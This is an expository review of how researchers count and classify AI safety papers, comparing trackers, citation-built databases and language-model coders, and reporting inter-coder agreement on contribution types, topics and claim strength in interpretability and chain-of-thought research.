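The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight means supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. None of the other eleven subdomains had more than 55 papers. Control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, had 9.

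The makers published their prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can dispute any label. They concede that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They revised the prompt until it classified papers fairly by their own criteria, but their account of the results doesn't compare its labels with human ones, so the 4.2% figure has no error rate.

*Whose Safety?* fills in part of what is missing. It used nearly the same four classes and other DeepSeek models, and its ten conferences include the tracker's three. The shares of safety papers are very close:

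| Year | Conference tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

This is good evidence that different coders using a similar definition get similar totals. It is weaker evidence that the totals are right, because models from one family may well make the same mistakes on the same abstracts.

The study also tested its labels against Gemma 4, a model from another family, using the same prompts. At the first stage, the two models decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and they agreed on 98% of papers, with a κ of 0.89. At the second stage, they judged whether that concern was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal, and the study excluded papers where it was a side note. Agreement fell to 85% and κ to 0.46, although AC1 was 0.79 because most papers passed. One of the researchers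 reviewed 34 of the second-stage disagreements and sided with the study's own model in 29.

That second question removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates, nearly a third. Models are evidently much better at detecting that a paper concerns safety than at judging whether it concerns safety enough to count. A team that skipped the second question would report a much higher share of safety papers than a team that asked it, even if both defined safety the same way.

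### Following citations

A researcher new to AI safety built a database in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude, mainly to find papers and datasets for new projects. Claude first searched for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, and found about 350 papers. The researcher then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000. Claude confidently judged roughly 3,000 of them to be about AI safety, then read, summarised and tagged those. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

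A citation search can find a paper whose abstract contains none of the expected words. *Refusal Tracing* would turn up if it cited at least three of the starting papers, but with only two, Claude would never see it. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting list. They also depend on when a paper was written, because papers can only cite earlier work, and a 2020 paper has few chances to cite a list made up largely of later work. The database's maker expects it to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular, so a graph of its papers by year would exaggerate the field's growth.

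The maker also switched from one Claude model to a cheaper one partway through, using the cheaper one for about 70% of the papers. The switch matters little for a search tool, but in a map, differences between how the two models code papers can be mistaken for a change in the literature.

Citations also favour researchers who read one another's work. *Mind the Gap!* found that 83% of co-author links in its network joined people in the same camp, safety or ethics. If researchers cite roughly the people they work with, following citations from a starting list of one camp's papers will find few from the other. Defining the field by community could also leave out many papers. In the conference tracker, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so requiring such a link would exclude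 most of the field's recent growth.

### What never reaches the coders

Where a team looks for papers limits the map as much as the definition does.

| | ETO | Conference tracker | Claude-built database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Yes, with an English title or abstract | No | Mostly those also posted as preprints |
| Preprints | Yes | No | Yes, if they cite the starting papers |
| Workshop papers | If its sources list them | No | If posted as preprints |
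| Blog and forum posts | No | No | Few |
| Unpublished company research | No | No | No |

Omitting blog posts matters more in AI safety than it would in most sciences. An earlier collection of alignment research that included them had 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and only 707 preprints. When the Claude-built database came out, a reader noticed that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpretability. Critics of a 2024 map of AI companies' safety research pointed out that searches can also miss papers they were meant to find.

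ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that displays the counts, warns that military and commercial research may never be written up, and that nobody knows how including it would change the figures. The missing research is unlikely to be spread evenly across topics, because a company has more reason to withhold a test of whether its model can help build a weapon than a paper on interpretability.

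The tracker's 9 papers on control show that control is rare at three conferences. The tracker's makers say that a large part of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. A funder would need to check those sources before treating the 9 as a measure of neglect. Similarly, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* are on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That study excluded workshops, preprints and the conference tracks reserved for datasets and benchmarks.

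### Safety and its neighbours

Most disputes over which papers belong to AI safety involve work on reliability, fairness or general capabilities. The same paper often gets a different classification under each of the two sets of written rules below.

| The paper's subject | ETO | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier resist tampered pictures | Safety | Reliability |
| Making a language model resist malicious prompts | Safety | Safety |
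| Gender bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics, unless it is mainly treated as a frontier safety problem |
| Explaining a loan decision to the applicant | Safety | Ethics |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Usually not safety | Ethics |
| A more efficient way to train any model | Not safety | General machine learning |

Both teams have a case. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign can kill someone, so it would be odd not to count research on preventing such errors as safety research. But if every improvement in reliability counts as safety, the total will include ordinary product development and tell a funder little about work on preventing loss of control of advanced systems. *Whose Safety?* keeps reliability separate for this reason. It took its narrow definition from the safety policies of AI companies, because those policies determine which risks make a company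 act.

Some papers contribute to both safety and capabilities. Suppose a team trains a chatbot on human preferences and finds that it follows instructions better. This is alignment training, the second-largest subdomain in the tracker, but it also makes the chatbot a better product. A coder who may choose only one class has to decide whether the paper is mainly about safety or capabilities. Under ETO's rule, a paper is less likely to qualify as safety research if it relies on benchmark gains as critical evidence. This would exclude some of these papers, but it would also penalise a safety method whose inventors had tested it properly on standard benchmarks.

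Keywords are a poor way to identify AI safety papers. "Alignment" can refer to human values or to matching up two medical images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. *Mind the Gap!* started with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the papers that matched. This check could remove a paper about medical images, but it could not add a relevant paper that used none of the keywords.

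### Definition or error?

CSET concluded in a 2023 report on AI research as a whole that the method of selecting papers affects the findings. It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from definitions and how much from mistakes in applying them. ETO puts safety at about 2% of all AI articles in English from 2018 to 2023, while the tracker's figures work out at 0.9% of papers at three selective conferences from 2019 to 2023. Because these shares cover different sets of papers, the gap could remain even if both sources had applied the same definition without mistakes.

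A fairer test changes one thing at a time within a single collection. *Whose Safety?* classifies 2,182 of its 69,290 papers (3.1%) as safety papers. It classifies another 1,778 as ethics papers on fairness and discrimination, and a broader definition of safety would include most of these. Counting all 1,778 as safety papers would raise the share to 5.7% without anyone reading a paper differently. Including reliability would raise it further.

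Classification mistakes would probably change the share less than the definition of AI safety does. If the two models disagreed on 15% of the safety candidates at the second stage, and every disagreement went the same way, the share would fall to 2.5% or rise to 3.8%. The first stage adds some uncertainty, since a 2% disagreement rate across the whole collection amounts to about 1,400 papers. But those disagreements include ethics papers, and the researchers had set the first stage to keep doubtful papers so that the second could remove them. This comparison covers only errors that a second model can reveal, because nobody checked the papers on which both models gave the same answer.

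Two studies can find similar shares of safety papers without agreeing on which papers count. In *Mind the Gap!*, pure safety papers make up 2.8% of the 102,329 papers searched, or 3.4% with mixed papers included. The share in *Whose Safety?* is 3.1%, although its researchers found that *Mind the Gap!* used a broader safety class, which included robustness and explainability. *Mind the Gap!* didn't find a clearly higher share, perhaps partly because it had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, a year when safety research was unusually common.

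Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in both the tracker and *Whose Safety?*, but the split between them differs. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, while *Whose Safety?* has 127 and 422. The two cover different years and conferences, so the match at 25% may be partly luck. Even so, a funder comparing them would be wise to add the categories together before deciding that either was neglected.

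A definition can also create part of a trend. Under the rules in *Whose Safety?*, a paper on adversarial attacks belongs to reliability if the target is a narrow vision model and to safety if it is a language model. If a research group that has studied such attacks on vision models for years switches to language models in 2023, its work starts to count as safety, even though the group may be asking much the same questions. Many researchers turned to language models in those years, so some of the rise from 0.5% to 6.4% must come from this switch, though the published shares can't show how much.

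The study's main finding, that no safety paper names Black communities, raises the same difficulty, because the study's rules class most work on social bias as ethics. The researchers acknowledge this and added measures that don't depend on how a paper was classed. One was the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in terms of safety, which supports the finding. But the 254 came only from papers already classed as safety or ethics, so they would not include a study of racial errors in face recognition that the model had classed as reliability.

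## How well coders agree on contribution type, topic and method

After a team chooses which papers belong on the map, coders decide what each one contributes. Authors seem like the ideal coders because they know their papers best. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, can test this because their main conferences have asked authors to label their own papers since 2023.

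### Authors against experts

Researchers submit papers to those conferences through a shared system, the ACL Rolling Review. Its form lists 11 types of contribution, and authors tick every type that fits. The organisers want reviewers to recognise the less common kinds of paper and judge them fairly.

In *Towards Reliable Paper Contributions Annotation in the ACL Rolling Review*, Aubert-Béduchaud, Boudin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 papers whose authors had selected an average of 2.1 contribution types per paper. Authors labelled 1,139 papers as engineering experiments and 893 as analyses of models, but only 65 as reproduction studies, 43 as surveys and 41 as position papers.

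The form names the types without defining them, so the researchers wrote a four-part definition for each. The entry for surveys starts with a general description (papers that bring together the literature on a topic), then lists what such papers usually do, such as grouping trends and pointing out gaps. For doubtful cases, it adds that a survey must go well beyond an ordinary related-work section. It ends with sample sentences typical of surveys.

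Four experts then used these definitions to relabel 207 of the papers, spending about eight minutes on each. They were an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees reviewing), a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. They were told to label only substantial, deliberate contributions.

Agreement was α = 0.55 among the experts and 0.47 between authors and experts. Both are below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.16, for one of the students and the postdoc, to 0.81, for the postdoc and the area chair. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each pair coded about 25 papers if the six possible pairs evenly shared the roughly 149 papers that had two experts. The pair that scored 0.16 had scored 0.67 in an earlier pilot.

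For mapping a subfield, the results for each type are more useful than the averages. The table shows how many of the authors' labels no expert confirmed.

| Contribution type | Authors' labels | Confirmed by no expert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 114 | 0 | 0% |
| Survey | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Data resources | 67 | 7 | 10% |
| Model analysis and interpretability | 90 | 29 | 32% |
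| Low-compute settings and efficiency | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Data analysis | 38 | 18 | 47% |
| Low-resource settings | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| Public software and pre-trained models | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| Theory | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Position paper | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Reproduction study | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| All types | 436 | 124 | 28% |

Experts rejected 0 of the 114 engineering experiment labels, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues note that the experts favoured general labels, and a coder who called every paper an engineering experiment would also have confirmed all 114. The table leaves out labels that the experts added.

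The experts classed none of the papers they coded as reproduction studies, including the seven whose authors had labelled them that way. A map based on the authors' labels would show 65 reproduction studies in the full collection, while one based on the experts' labels might show almost none. Seven papers are too few to be sure, because even if experts accepted one such label in three, they would reject all seven about 6% of the time.

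### How the design shapes the figures

The team chose the four experts from those who agreed best in a pilot, where seven NLP researchers labelled 65 papers. The six pairs among the chosen four had averaged an α of 0.62 in the pilot, compared with about 0.43 for all pairs. This selection raises the expert figure. The pilot coders' feedback had also shaped the definitions, and two of the four experts co-wrote the study, so they may share an understanding that isn't in the written definitions. Other researchers working from the definitions alone would probably agree less.

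The selection of papers, by contrast, lowers the expert figure. One expert coded each paper, and a second joined only if the first expert's agreement with the authors fell below two thirds. If the team used the Jaccard index, as it had in the pilot, an expert who dropped one of an author's two labels would score one half, so the paper would get a second expert. The 0.55 covers only the 72% of papers that had two experts, so it leaves out most of the easy ones. Two experts coding all 207 would probably have agreed more often.

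This also complicates the comparison between 0.55 and 0.47, because the author figure includes the easy papers and would be lower without them. On the disputed papers, the experts therefore agreed with one another more than with the authors by a margin wider than 0.08.

Part of that gap comes from the instructions. The authors ticked labels on a form without definitions, while the experts had several pages of definitions and were told to ignore minor contributions. An author might reasonably tick "public software" because the paper links to its code, while an expert following the definition would leave it off. The study therefore compares two sets of instructions as well as two groups of coders. Separating their effects would require giving authors the definitions and asking them again.

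Using a second expert mostly improved the authors' results in the table of unconfirmed labels, because either expert could confirm a disputed label. With one expert per paper, the share of unconfirmed labels would have been higher than 28%.

### Language models on the same papers

Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues also had language models and simpler classifiers label the 207 papers. They scored each one against reference labels, which they set by majority vote among the experts and the authors. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of assigned labels that are right) with sensitivity $R$ (the share of right labels that the coder assigned):

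$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so the common types dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the types' separate scores, so surveys count as much as engineering experiments.

| Coder | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The papers' authors | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 with three examples and only the names of the types | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 with one example and the descriptions | 0.73 | 0.57 |
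| Mistral 7B with three examples and all but the sample sentences | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| SciBERT, trained on the authors' labels | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| A classifier based on word frequencies | 0.62 | 0.27 |

GPT-4.1 scores nearly as high as the authors on micro-F1. But a classifier that uses only word frequencies scores 0.62, so a coder can do fairly well on this measure by recognising the common types. On macro-F1, which gives rare types the same weight as common ones, the best GPT-4.1 setup scores 0.12 below the authors. That gap matters more than the near tie for anyone looking for neglected kinds of work.

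The authors' votes counted towards the reference labels, which raises their score of 0.76. On a paper with two experts, a label the authors had ticked needed only one expert's support to win a majority, while a label they had left out needed both. The models had no such advantage. They also saw only titles and abstracts, while the experts said they usually read introductions and conclusions too.

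Other choices make the models look better. The 0.74 is the best score from 15 GPT-4.1 setups tried on the same papers, and the others scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The worked examples also carried the authors' labels, so they showed the model how one of the voters labels papers. The results support the modest claim that GPT-4.1 coded the common types about as well as the authors did. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

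The definitions mainly made the models more selective. With no examples and only the names of the types, GPT-4.1 found 85% of the right labels, but only 55% of those it assigned were right. With the full definitions, it found 75%, and 65% of those it assigned were right. The gains were larger for smaller models. When GPT-4.1 was also given three examples, the definitions slightly lowered its score, perhaps because the examples reflected the authors' broad use of the labels, while the definitions reflected the experts' narrower use.

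### Other lists of contribution types

Researchers have proposed many lists besides the Rolling Review's, and they divide contributions differently. *The Nature of NLP* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2024) has eight types, three for new things (methods, datasets and tasks) and five for new knowledge (about methods, datasets, tasks, language or people). In human-computer interaction, a common list by Jacob Wobbrock and Julie Kientz has seven types: empirical, artifact, methodological, theoretical, dataset, survey and opinion.

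Here is how the invented paper *Refusal Tracing* might fare under four of these lists:

| List | The method | The dataset | The finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review (11 types) | Engineering experiment or model analysis | Data resources | Model analysis |
| New things and new knowledge (8 types) | New method | New dataset | Knowledge about methods |
| Human-computer interaction (7 types) | Methodological or artifact | Dataset | Empirical |
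| Knowledge-graph survey (5 types) | Method or technique | Resource | No category |

Every list has an obvious category for the dataset, but in three of the four lists the method could go in either of two categories. Two maps made with different lists could therefore give different counts of papers that offer methods, even if every coder followed the rules.

Pramanick and colleagues had coders label individual sentences in abstracts. One of the study's authors and a doctoral student coded the same 100 abstracts and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.82). This measure is related to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two coders. Because it corrects for chance, the raw agreement must have been higher than the 71% that Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues report when they cite this result. The author who took part in the test then coded the other 1,895 abstracts alone.

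A second team has since used the same eight types for *The Rise of AfricaNLP*. Three people coded contributions in a sample of 500 papers on African languages and reached an agreement score of 0.72. This suggests that the list works about as well for people who didn't invent it. However, people in the wider project checked labels that language models had proposed, and if the three coders also saw such suggestions, their labels would be more alike.

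In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) applied Wobbrock and Kientz's list to 153 papers about language models from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Their three coders reached an α of 0.866 for contribution type, the highest in this group, after four rounds of labelling ten papers, discussing their differences and revising the codebook. α was 0.633 over the 29 detailed codes they had started with. The 0.866 therefore measures agreement among coders who had practised together, and it may rest on as few as ten papers.

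Even then, they found it hard to tell methods from artifacts, because researchers often build a method into a tool. They decided to reserve "methodological" for methods of doing research, so a technique for making mobile apps would not count, although its inventors might well call it a method. The team found that 61% of the papers it coded contributed artifacts, compared with 24.5% at the conference as a whole, and suggested that language models may have made prototypes easier to build. But the 24.5% comes from Wobbrock and Kientz's work, so differences in coding could account for some of the gap.

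### Whole papers, sentences and fragments

Aubert-Béduchaud and colleagues argue that sentences are easier to code than whole papers, which would help explain why Pramanick and colleagues' coders agreed more often than their own. But another project suggests that smaller units reduce agreement.

*Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph* (D'Souza and Auer, 2021) describes NLPContributionGraph, a scheme for turning a paper's contributions into a database. The annotator marks the sentences that state a contribution, then marks the important phrases in them and joins the phrases into triples, statements of the form (subject, relation, object). For example, a sentence about adding features computed by neural networks yields the triple ("adding features", "computed by", "neural networks"). The annotator files everything under 12 headings, such as research problem, model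 and results.

One specialist annotated 50 papers and did so again two weeks later. Comparing the two passes gives these F1 scores:

| What the annotator chose | F1 between the passes |
|---|---|
| Headings that apply to the paper | 79.6% |
| Sentences that state a contribution | 67.9% |
| Phrases within those sentences | 41.8% |
| Triples made from the phrases | 22.3% |

These scores reflect more than the specialist's consistency. The specialist could see the first annotations during the second pass, which should have raised the scores. The scheme also changed between passes, which lowered them. The specialist merged some headings, started marking titles as contribution sentences and cut long phrases into shorter ones. Errors also accumulate down the table, because missing a sentence in the first pass also means missing all its phrases and triples.

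D'Souza, Auer and Pedersen (2021) report in *SemEval-2021 Task 11* that the same specialist later annotated several hundred more papers, and that seven teams competed to build systems that could reproduce the annotations. The best system found the contribution sentences with an F1 of only 57.3%, but its F1 of 46.4% for phrases was higher than the 41.8% between the specialist's own two passes. A system can't predict labels that follow no pattern, so the specialist was probably more consistent under the finished rules than the two passes suggest.

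The evidence on small units appears to conflict because some coders must choose the units as well as label them. A coder who labels sentences gets the units ready-made and only has to decide what each one does. A coder who labels a whole paper has to weigh its parts and decide which ones matter enough. A coder who marks phrases must also decide where each one begins and ends, and two people can disagree on that even when they understand the sentence the same way. Sentences seem a good compromise for mapping a field, provided readers remember that the result counts statements rather than papers.

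### Topic and method

Three of these projects coded contribution type and topic with the same team, so they allow a fairer comparison than figures from different studies.

| Papers on | Contribution type | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| African languages | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Knowledge graphs | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Language models at CHI | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Agreement on topic is lower every time, as expected if coding topics takes more knowledge of the field, but the gap is clear only for African languages. The knowledge-graph figures come from two of the survey's authors coding 50 papers, so each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15. Those coders also assigned each paper a research type, such as a solution proposal or an evaluation in industry, and agreed most on that (κ = 0.87). Schneider and colleagues chose one research type per paper from a short list, but chose tasks from a long, branching list.

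The topic list in *The Rise of AfricaNLP* may explain the larger gap. It comes from the Rolling Review's research areas and mixes tasks, methods and themes, so it includes both machine translation and efficient methods for languages with little data. A paper on translating into Hausa with a small dataset plausibly fits both topics, and coders have to decide whether to give it both labels.

The most thorough test of topic coding is in *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers check AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps. Two reviewers independently assigned each of the 262 papers, rather than just a sample, to one of five main concerns, using a codebook the team had fixed beforehand. They agreed on 226 papers (86%), with a κ of 0.81.

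The published counts also make it possible to work out agreement on each concern:

| Main concern | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 105 | 104 | 95 | 0.91 |
| Several agents working together | 47 | 47 | 42 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 61 | 69 | 53 | 0.82 |
| Regulation | 35 | 32 | 27 | 0.81 |
| Whether evidence stays valid over time | 14 | 10 | 9 | 0.75 |

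Validity over time, the gap the review highlights, is also the category on which the reviewers agreed least. The finding that few papers address it still holds, because the category is the smallest by either reviewer's count. A list of the papers in it would be less reliable, because the reviewers agreed on only 9 of the 15 that either of them put there.

Most of the 36 disagreements were at a few boundaries between categories. Twelve were between behaviour and safety, and six were between regulation and safety. The team had expected difficulty at four boundaries and written rules for them, but 26 of the disagreements were still at those four. The rules may have prevented many more.

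The first reviewer also recoded 85 papers after a week and gave 73 of them (86%) the same label. The 85 included every paper whose label the reviewer had been less sure of, so the reviewer's consistency across the whole collection was probably higher. Six of the 12 changes were between behaviour and safety, the same categories that divided the two reviewers. Their disagreement is therefore more likely to come from an unclear boundary between the categories than from a difference of opinion.

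The κ of 0.81 applies only to the coding of each paper's main concern. The review also sorts papers by kind of evidence, such as benchmarks or monitoring during operation, but one reviewer did all of that coding. Mirto and colleagues say so, but a reader who saw only the 0.81 might assume that it covered the whole map.

Agreement on methods depends on what coders have to record. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) tested the codebook for *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* on 18 papers about relation extraction, the task of pulling facts such as a writer's birthplace out of text. Three coders labelled each paper. They agreed perfectly on whether a survey had used a systematic method and substantially on which pre-trained model a paper used, but only moderately on the task, the type of input and whether the work dealt with sentences or whole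 documents.

The test was small, and the perfect score is based on four surveys. The coders could also talk to one another as they worked, which raises agreement. But the team counted only identical sets of labels as agreement, which lowers the score, since coders who shared two labels out of three counted as disagreeing. One coder then labelled the full collection alone.

### Labels from scholarly databases

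A team could avoid coding topics and methods by using the labels that scholarly databases already attach to papers. Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo, in *Are Scientific Annotations Consistently Represented across Science Knowledge Graphs?*, compared four such databases on 70 AI papers. OpenAlex and OpenAIRE label papers automatically, while contributors fill in the Open Research Knowledge Graph by hand. Papers with Code, which closed in 2025, combined automatic labels with human curation.

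The four databases attached 2,756 labels to the 70 papers. One researcher read the titles and abstracts and judged 1,046 of the labels relevant and neither too broad nor too narrow. Even among these, no paper had a label that appeared in all four databases. OpenAlex and OpenAIRE shared 71 labels, about one per paper, and no other pair shared more than 18.

Some of the rejected labels were plainly wrong. OpenAlex filed "Pride and Prejudice", a paper about language models that favour their own output, under law and political science. Papers with Code tagged a technical report on a language model with what looks like spam about phoning an airline.

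These results exaggerate the disagreement because the comparison required identical wording, which made "language modeling" and "language modelling" count as different labels. The databases also have different purposes, so one may record a broad discipline and another a specific technique, and both can be right. One person made the relevance judgments, and nobody checked whether someone else would have made the same ones. Still, a funder who used each database to find neglected AI topics would get four different answers, even if there were high agreement within each database's own procedure.

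### What makes a category hard to code

Rarity can't fully explain low agreement, although rare categories have a reputation for it. In the Rolling Review, agreement was low for theory, position papers and reproduction studies, but the experts confirmed all five surveys. In Pramanick and colleagues' coding, new datasets made up only 2.2% of the labels and had the highest κ of the eight types, at 0.76. The intervals are too wide to rank the types firmly.

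Surveys and datasets are also alike in that authors announce them in standard words, such as "this survey" and "we release a dataset", which leave a coder little to decide. Few authors write "this is a theory paper". Standard wording may explain why Pang and colleagues had their highest agreement, an α of 0.887, on the limitations and risks that papers acknowledge, since 95% of their papers had a section with "limitations" in its title.

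Coders have more trouble when almost every paper has some of a feature and they must decide whether it has enough to count. Many NLP papers link to their code, and many papers that propose a method also analyse how the model behaves. The experts rejected 59% of the authors' software labels but only 10% of their data-resource labels. The two language models in *Whose Safety?* had the same trouble classifying whether safety was a main concern. Rules that use "substantial" or "notable" as the threshold don't specify how much is enough.

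Coders also disagree because definitions overlap, and careful writing doesn't always prevent this. In the Rolling Review study, the new definition of low-resource settings covers papers with limited computing power, and its first sample sentence describes such a case, but low-compute settings are a separate type. Experts failed to confirm about half of the authors' labels for each type. The boundary between behaviour and safety in Mirto and colleagues' review is harder to fix by editing, because a test of whether an agent avoids harmful actions is about both. If coders could apply both labels, they would again have to decide how much of each is enough.

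A team can also raise agreement by merging categories, but, like labelling papers by set phrases, this has a drawback. If Mirto and colleagues had combined behaviour and safety, their reviewers would have agreed on 238 papers instead of 226, but a funder could not have used the map to see how much of the work is about safety.

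## How well coders agree on what a paper found or claims

Ana and Ben couldn't agree whether the invented paper *Refusal Tracing* found that safety training fails in long conversations. A codebook rule on whether to respect or ignore hedges such as "suggests" could settle part of their dispute. If they must also judge whether the evidence supports the claim, they need to work out whether weaker features make a chatbot answer harmful requests, which *Refusal Tracing* didn't test.

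Neither judgment establishes whether the claim is true. A later experiment might confirm the claim about safety training even if a coder was right to mark it as stronger than its evidence.

Two reviews of machine-learning research suggest how much harder it is to agree on what a paper found or claims. The coders for *Machine learning in business process management* (2024) labelled methods and concepts. Their chance-corrected agreement was above 0.6 for all but three of these, which had values between 0.45 and 0.5. *NIPS* (2018) examined whether papers had demonstrated that their algorithms worked. Its three pairs of reviewers had κ values of 0.61 to 0.72 on whether a paper gave confidence intervals, but only 0.09 to 0.58 on one question about baselines, the existing methods that a new algorithm should beat. Reviewers can differ over what counts as a proper comparison, whereas they can check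 directly whether a paper prints a confidence interval.

### The strength of a claim

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured how often interpretability researchers describe their results more strongly than their methods justify. They coded each claim twice on a ladder of three causal levels, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording implies. They counted a claim as an overclaim if its wording was on a higher level than its method.

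| Level | Question about refusals | Methods that reach it | Wording that asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do these features appear when the model refuses? | Predicting refusals from internal activity | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the features change how often it refuses? | Switching parts of the model off or replacing their activity | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
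| 3. Counterfactual | Would this particular answer have been different without them? | Tests that a mechanism is necessary or unique | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

If *Refusal Tracing* had only predicted refusals from the features but still said that the model "encodes" refusal there, its claim would be two levels too high.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers, picked out 186 claims and assigned each claim's level. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Opus 4.5 coded 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%) as overclaims. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then recoded all the claims using the same codebook. Before seeing the results, the researchers defined substantial agreement as α above 0.6.

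| | Level of the method | Level of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's α | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Claims on which all seven models agreed | 69.9% | 34.4% |
| Average level, from lowest model to highest | 1.62 to 1.78 | 2.12 to 2.56 |

The models agreed well enough to meet the standard on methods but not on wording. The standard was fairly lenient, since even 0.66 is just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions.

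The headline figure, the share of claims coded as overclaims, depends heavily on which model does the coding. It was 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 and 65.6% with Mistral Large. Their average levels for the methods were almost identical (1.75 and 1.77), so the difference comes almost entirely from how they coded the authors' language.

Opus 4.5 didn't reproduce its own result either. When the researchers reran it through an automated pipeline with one fixed prompt, the share of claims it coded as overclaims fell from 53.5% (99 claims) to 41.9% (78 claims). In the original coding, it had worked interactively, with tools for finding papers and people overseeing it. That may have made the original labels better, but nobody has coded all the claims by hand, so there is no way to tell which rate is closer to what a careful human coder would find.

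Joshi and colleagues conclude that "roughly half" of claims use language that is too strong. When they reclassified 12 overclaims that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47%, so they give a range of 47–54%. That range is too narrow because it comes from changing one rule in one set of labels. Their 95% interval of about 44% to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder, and the rates from DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large both fall outside it. "Between a third and two thirds" would be a safer summary.

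The word "encodes" illustrates why the coders had trouble. Interpretability researchers often use it to mean only that they can read some information out of a model's internal activity. The codebook places the word on the third level, so a paper that uses it to describe a simple prediction study counts as overclaiming by two levels. But a checklist for authors at the end of the same study gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the first level, so a coder who followed the checklist would find no overclaim.

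The codebook also treats "may encode" like "encodes", because the researchers wanted to measure what a policymaker who skims the abstract might take away. That aim is reasonable, but it means the labels describe how readers would probably react, and the study didn't test any readers.

All seven models received the same 186 extracted claims, so the α of 0.56 doesn't measure whether they would have picked out the same claims from the papers. An overclaim also doesn't mean that the result is wrong. One of the worked examples describes a paper whose wording was too strong by the codebook's rules, although several groups had independently replicated its findings.

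### What a method takes for granted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It may not reflect how the model actually arrived at the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, wanted to know how many researchers rely on it anyway. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers into five levels:

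- **Level 0:** the authors don't present the reasoning text as a way to understand the model.
- **Level 1:** they do, but only in passing.
- **Level 2:** they show the text to people as an explanation, but nothing else in the paper depends on it.
- **Level 3:** part of their method treats the text as a true account of what the model did.
- **Level 4:** they rely on it for safety, for example to detect deception.

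GPT-4o was prompted to separate levels 3 and 4 from the lower levels by imagining a proof that the text does not reflect the model's computation, then asking which of the paper's claims would fail. It placed 18.6% of the papers at level 3 and 3.1% at level 4, which gives the headline figure of 21.7%.

The researchers also classified 100 of the papers by hand, without looking at GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels differed by at most one level for 80% of the papers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-4o put 78.3% of the full collection at levels 0, 1 or 2, so assigning level 1 to every paper would have come within one level of GPT-4o's label 78.3% of the time. The measure also counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as agreement, although the headline result depends on that boundary.

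GPT-4o placed 10 papers at level 3 or 4 that the human annotator placed lower, nine of them at level 0. Most of these papers used the reasoning text as part of their method, for instance by rewarding a model for good reasoning steps or by pruning unnecessary ones. Their authors might prefer the text to be faithful, but they didn't claim that it explained the model.

The prompt supports both readings. Its examples of level 3 include rewarding individual reasoning steps, but a rule assigns level 0 to any paper that uses the reasoning text only to improve accuracy and makes no claim about interpretability. GPT-4o seems to have followed the examples, while the annotator seems to have followed the rule. The scale combines what the authors say about the reasoning text with what their method requires to be true of it. A codebook could ask about these separately.

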